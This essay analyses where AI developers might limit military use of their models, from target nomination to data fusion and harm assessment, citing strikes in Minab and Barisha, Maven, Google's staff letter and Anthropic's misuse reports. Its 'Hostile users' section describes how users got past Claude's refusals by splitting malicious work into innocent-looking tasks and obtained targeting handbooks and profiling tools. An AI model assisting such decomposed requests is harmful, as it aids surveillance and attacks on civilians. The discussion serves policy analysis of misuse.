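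A bridge becomes a military objective through its use or purpose. A model might infer from heavy lorries crossing at night that a bridge is carrying ammunition, when the lorries are actually delivering flour. An engineer's report that the enemy has reinforced the bridge for tanks is much better evidence. The objects-only limit would allow a nomination based on either, because it ignores how the model reached its conclusion. The limit also rests on the assumption that mistakes about objects do less harm than mistakes about people, which is true of an empty warehouse but not of a school or a bridge at rush hour.

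The best reason to treat people separately is that a person's status can change within minutes. A fighter may surrender, and a civilian who carried ammunition this morning may have gone home. A commander's status is more stable, since members of an enemy's armed forces are generally lawful targets unless they are wounded, have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight. With a commander, the more likely mistakes are to pick another man with the same name or to bomb a house the commander has left. Analysts often find a commander by following a phone, so a rule against inferring from behaviour must specify whether it covers only who is a target or also where that person is. A wrong location can kill strangers, as a wrong name can, so the rule should cover both unless a person confirms the identification.

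The man whose phone fits a profile is in the most danger, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a region has *F* fighters and *C* other people, and a profile matches a share *h* of the fighters and a share *m* of everyone else. Then

share of matches who are fighters = *hF* / (*hF* + *mC*).

If a population of one million includes 1,000 fighters, and the profile matches 90% of the fighters but only 1% of everyone else, it marks 900 fighters and 9,990 others. Only about 8% of the people it marks are fighters. For 90% of those marked to be fighters, the profile could match no more than about one in 10,000 of the others. These numbers are invented, but fighters are usually a small minority, so even a profile that sounds accurate can mark mostly civilians. Some of those civilians will be drivers, doctors or brothers who phone the same people fighters do.

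Requiring sources would not protect this man, because the sources would be the phone records that made him look suspicious. A no-strike list would probably not include him either, since it consists mostly of places. Even a correct match would show only whom he had called, while the legal test is whether he belongs to an armed force or is taking part in hostilities now. Villar's objection applies well to systems like Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

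The last two limits work better together, because the sourcing rule might have saved the school and the rule against inference from behaviour would protect the man with the phone. Applying the sourcing rule also doesn't depend on which officer is asking or why, since the dates are either in the files the model receives or visibly missing. But the model cannot detect a false date or verify that the person who confirmed the site's use actually looked.

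### Why not leave it to validation?

Supporters of AI nomination reply that a proposed target must still be validated. The former official told the Post that legal advisers review nominations and that a three-star commander usually approves them. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, argues that American forces are instead approving AI-generated targets in bulk in Iran without seriously reviewing the danger to civilians, and that this is a war crime. Batt is a fellow at the Tech Justice Law Project, which joined a court brief making the same argument. Batt's detailed evidence of approvals within seconds comes from Gaza.

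The Minab strike supports a narrower criticism, which is that validation can catch a nomination that contradicts the record but usually misses an error in the record itself, because a lawyer who reads it will make the same mistake as the analyst. Three people familiar with the vetting process said that older targets in Iran may not have been vetted again because of the speed and scale of the operation.

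A model that refuses to help may also leave civilians worse off, because it might have found a missile store in the desert that the commander could attack instead of one beside a clinic. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that militaries rarely ask for AI features to prevent them.

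A developer could keep much of this benefit by letting its model give reasons for removing targets from a list but not add any. Staff may then assume that a target is cleared if the model doesn't object to it, as some of Maven's users seem to have done. The model should therefore list what it has not checked for each site, such as whether anyone has photographed the building this year. But since the model could not add targets, the desert store would be on the list only if an analyst had already thought of it.

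### When does a search become a nomination?

A ban on nominating targets would be easy to evade if the model could still search and rank. An analyst who may not ask for targets could ask for buildings that lorries visit after dark, and the results would include a warehouse that the model would have refused to nominate.

The useful distinction is between requests for facts and requests for conclusions about military status. "List every building where lorries arrived after dark" is a request for facts. The analyst chose the criterion, anyone can check the answer against the images, and the list may well include civilian buildings. To answer "Which of these buildings probably hold missiles?", the model has to judge what each building is for, and if it names a warehouse, it is proposing that warehouse as a target. Ranking sites by their value as targets is also nomination, whereas ranking them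 by the number of vehicles is only counting.

A model can often make this distinction from the wording alone, even when it cannot tell whether the user is a targeteer or an aid worker. A determined analyst could ask about lorries, guards and radio masts separately and combine the answers. But the analyst would then be choosing the criteria and drawing the conclusion, and Villar wants people to keep making those judgements.

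Reporting a fact can get people killed if an officer acts on it at once. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A rule against nominating targets would not have covered this case, because the software had only detected a vehicle.

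## Should a model refuse as early as collection and fusion?

To keep its model out of attacks like the one at Barisha, a developer would have to refuse while analysts are still gathering and combining information, before anyone proposes a target. In April 2026, Google employees asked their company to go further and refuse all classified military work, which would have ruled out even translating an intercepted call.

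### The employees' letter

More than 600 people, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed the letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A classified network has no connection to Google's own systems, so the company can't tell what officers ask its model or what they do with the answers, as The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains. The signers therefore warned that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and concluded that Google could be sure of avoiding any association with such uses only by rejecting all classified work. L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reports that employees considered Google's proposed contract limits unenforceable, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems.

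The employees were largely right about visibility. Anthropic said it could not see into such networks either. OpenAI says it can check how the military uses its models, but it can't follow an answer after an officer copies it into a target folder.

Their conclusion is right only if Google needs a guarantee. Someone who thinks even distant help with a wrong is wrong may well want one. But the employees promised in their letter that refusing would keep Google from being associated with harm. Refusing might not prevent the harm, because the Pentagon had already signed with OpenAI and xAI, whose models could translate the same calls. One organiser asked Google to refuse only "for now", so the employees might accept classified work if the company found a way to check how the military used its models.

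Whether a network is classified is also a poor guide to how dangerous the work on it is, because an analyst can learn a great deal about a target from public sources alone. In March Google had given the Pentagon's three million staff access to Gemini agents on unclassified networks, and the letter did not ask Google to withdraw them.

The next day, news broke that Google had signed the deal. A Google spokesperson quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) gave logistics, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance as examples of the company's government work. In 2018, about 4,000 employee signatures and at least 12 resignations led Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse, but that contract was worth only a few million dollars. Nolan (2026) judges in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*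 that the employees now have much less leverage.

### Cheap files on everyone

A better argument for an early limit is that once data has been combined, targeting people takes little work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) points out that the work required to target people protects them more than secrecy does. Much of the information needed to identify and find someone is online or for sale, but intelligence agencies have never had enough analysts to put it together for everybody.

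Anthropic's researchers tested models on the "find" and "fix" steps. In one test, models read simulated social media posts from protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, matched accounts that belonged to the same person, and sorted the people by how interesting they would be to an investigator. A typical case was 37,000 words long and would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, which newer versions have since succeeded, finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

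In another test, the models had to work out where photographs were taken, without any location data. Across 6,000 photographs, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres and placed nearly 24% within one kilometre. The researchers also gave six models a week of posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one model guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had named a street, a venue or a university hall. Another 17 revealed their location through dialect, local television or sports teams, and the researchers attributed the remaining 23 mostly to lucky guesses.

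An error of 37 kilometres is too large for aiming a bomb, and Anthropic accepts that the tests resemble monitoring people in cities more than finding someone on a battlefield. But an army can store the results and search them later. To find every man whose phone fits a profile, it must first link the records of a whole population. A simple database search can then produce the names. A general model that linked the records but refused to nominate people would be refusing only a step that the army could easily do without it.

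This argument applies to people much more than to buildings. Combining five photographs of the warehouse near the clinic doesn't make it any easier to attack its neighbours.

### Does the reason stop at the border?

Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance already applies at this stage, and for a similar reason. Amodei objected that the American government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A record of one bus journey or website visit reveals very little, but AI can combine thousands of them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and do so for millions of people. No single record would give a model grounds to refuse, so the limit has to apply to the combination.

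That reasoning doesn't depend on nationality, yet the limit covers only domestic surveillance. One argument for treating citizens differently is that a government can arrest and prosecute its own people, and they need some privacy to organise against it and vote it out. Also, Amodei's stated concern is with democratic values, and watching a foreign army doesn't threaten American democracy.

That explains why citizens might deserve extra protection, but it doesn't show that foreigners need none. A man in a war zone may be killed because his file is wrong, without the chance to go to court that an American would usually have.

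Microsoft's rule also applies abroad. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls from broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review and said its standard terms prohibited such use. In September it cut the unit off from some services. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this principle "in every country around the world", according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*.

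The unit had collected millions of calls. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance* mentions reports that the data supported military operations, so the worry that mass collection can lead to attacks is more than theoretical. Microsoft restricted one use of its products but, as Amnesty International points out, continued to supply the Israeli defence ministry with others.

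The case also supports the Google employees' point about visibility. Although the data was on Microsoft's own cloud, the company opened its review only after a newspaper report. But unlike a supplier to a classified network, Microsoft could switch the services off once it knew how they were being used.

A rule like Microsoft's would allow ordinary military intelligence. Analysts could still translate the call about the crates, because they suspect a particular warehouse, but they could not record every call in the town and open a file on each caller. Anthropic's contract limit would allow both if the town was abroad and the work was lawful.

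### The same work protects people

An army also needs collection and fusion to find out what it must not hit. A clinic that opened last month gets onto the no-strike list because somebody connects a local announcement with a recent photograph. An analyst who learns from an intercepted call that a missile launcher will move tonight can warn the town within its range. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's plans for protecting civilians called for staff to map in real time where civilians were before an attack. A model that refused to combine data in wartime would refuse to help with any of this.

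The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) reports the disputed 97% saving in the time needed to validate information about civilians. The centre developed a layer for Maven's map that shows the civilian environment, and an AI assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians. In a pilot, the centre and an industry partner connected the assistant to Maven. The saving came in a Scarlet Dragon exercise, where civil affairs staff used the assistant.

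A 97% cut would reduce a 100-minute job to three minutes. The department published neither the original time nor an error rate, so the staff may have checked the same facts faster or checked fewer of them. Shoker and Dorsey, who dispute the figure, also ask why the military was not already using these tools if they protect civilians. A serving defence official was more favourable in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), saying that the Maven layer gave civilians a "better layer of protection". Neither the official nor the department has published evidence that the Maven layer changed a decision to strike.

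According to the Department of War, the layer can support targeting and fires as well as civil affairs, and three Army corps asked for the assistant partly to improve their targeting. A planner who sees that forty families live beside one missile store and nobody lives near another will attack the second, so the map both protects the families and helps to choose a target. An army that wanted to kill civilians could use the same map to find them.

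Protective and harmful fusion happen at the same stage, so a developer can distinguish them better by looking at the data. To protect the families, the planner needs to know roughly how many people are in each building at night, but hardly ever needs their names. A file on each caller, however, is useless without an identity. Anthropic's public policy already distinguishes aggregated analysis from tracking individuals.

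### After the strike

Combat assessment is also information work. If analysts go on to recommend a second strike, they are proposing a target, and any limit on target nomination should apply to that recommendation. Refusing to help measure civilian harm is much harder to defend.

The American military currently measures very little of the civilian harm from its strikes. Admiral Cooper said in May that Central Command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. The Intercept reports that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after the use of 13,629 munitions. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. The Pentagon also stopped work on a shared database of civilian harm in 2025.

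Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compare each of the 13,000 targets struck in those first weeks with photographs, news reports and hospital records. Checking them all would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years' work for the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team. A general model could make a first pass in days and list the strikes that most need a human investigator. According to the Department of War, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, recommended using AI to analyse this kind of data in large wars. A model's refusal would not save anyone already hit, and it would make an out-of-date label like the one on the school in Minab more likely to go uncorrected until the next strike.

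Assessments do sometimes lead the military to acknowledge civilian deaths. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Pentagon's latest annual report on civilian casualties concedes that three American strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed more than 150 civilians. One strike hit a port and another hit a migrant detention centre. Another 18 incidents were still under investigation.

A model could also make assessment worse. If it finds no reports of deaths in a town without internet access, a busy officer may record that nobody died. If the same model helped to write the target folder, it may treat the dead as fighters because the folder called the building a barracks. These risks are reasons to let a model open a case but never close one, and to have it work from evidence gathered after the strike, rather than reasons to refuse the work.

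Developers could also learn about their own models' mistakes from the military's harm assessments, but at present they rarely do. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) draws on hundreds of these assessments and finds that none explored the technology used to select the target. It concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in February 2024. The military first said there was no indication that AI was involved, then said it could not tell. A developer could ask, as a condition of supply, that the military record which model contributed to each target.

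### Hostile users

The users discussed so far have been American officers or their allies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people the company never meant to serve and whose activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They used ordinary accounts, often hiding their location, and Anthropic's public ban on surveillance and targeting software fully applied to them. Their cases therefore give some idea of how well a broad ban works in practice.

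An Iran-linked user had Claude help build a program that compiled "targeting handbooks" on American naval forces. The handbooks combined personnel names from military photo captions with ship and aircraft transponder codes and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The program also produced scripts for searching commercial satellite images. All of this came from public sources, and pieces that were fairly harmless by themselves became recommendations for an attack when combined.

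Another group worked in northern Yemen. The Houthi movement controls most of that area, but Anthropic does not name the Houthis. The group wanted guidance software for a rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another set of missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once, including one to write code, one to do research and one to review the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

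| User | What they wanted | Stage | What Claude or its filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked user | Handbooks for targeting American ships | Collection and fusion, nomination | No refusals reported |
| Group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | None, since this is weapons development | Blocked many requests but not all |
| Two Iranian security units | Profiles of dissidents and tools for harvesting identities | Collection and fusion | Refused explicit profiling, allowed many of the tools |
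| China-based researcher | Software ranking air-defence targets, with a scenario of 12 sites in Taiwan | Nomination, approval | No refusals reported |
| Russia-based freelancers | A drone swarm that selects targets and detonates by itself | Engagement, by software Claude helped to write | No refusals reported |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the cases where it reports refusals, Claude mostly refused people who said what they were doing. It turned down the Iranian units' open requests for profiles, yet one unit still used it to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a separate Iranian user who was building malware, but the user did better after splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A model can recognise a user's purpose only from the text it receives, which these users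 controlled.

A ban also comes too late for software the user already has. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, and Anthropic admits that closing the account did not affect it. The Russian group's drones were also meant to carry their own small model. Claude could help create an autonomous weapon without directing one, and a limit that covers only what Claude does during an attack would not prevent that help.

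### Stage, user, purpose and scale

A ban on all fusion would have covered the naval handbooks and every update to a no-strike list, but not the rockets in Yemen, which aren't part of any stage of the kill chain. A developer worried about hostile armies needs a rule about who may use the model.

Limiting access by user would cover all five cases in the table, but only if the company knew who each user was. This works best under a government contract, where the customer's identity is certain, as when OpenAI excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. But it doesn't restrict what approved customers do, and one of them may start an unjust war. Banned users can also turn to an open-weight model. Anthropic found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good as the leading models at linking accounts in its easy and medium test cases, but worse in the hard ones.

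A limit based on purpose, such as Microsoft's, most closely matches the moral objection. It lets a model count the families near a missile store but stops it from opening a file on each of them. But the company has to find out the customer's purpose, and the customer may hide it or change it after the work is done.

Scale is easier to check because whoever runs the servers can count how many named people a job covers without guessing what the user intends. A rule might let analysts combine records on a few dozen identified officers in an enemy missile force, given a reason for each, but forbid them to do the same for a whole town. Such a rule would not catch a handbook on twenty ships or protect one innocent man whose name was on a short list. A patient user could also split the town into many small jobs, so the count would have to run across accounts and over months. On a classified network,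 the military would have to keep that count itself, and the developer would need a contractual right to see it.
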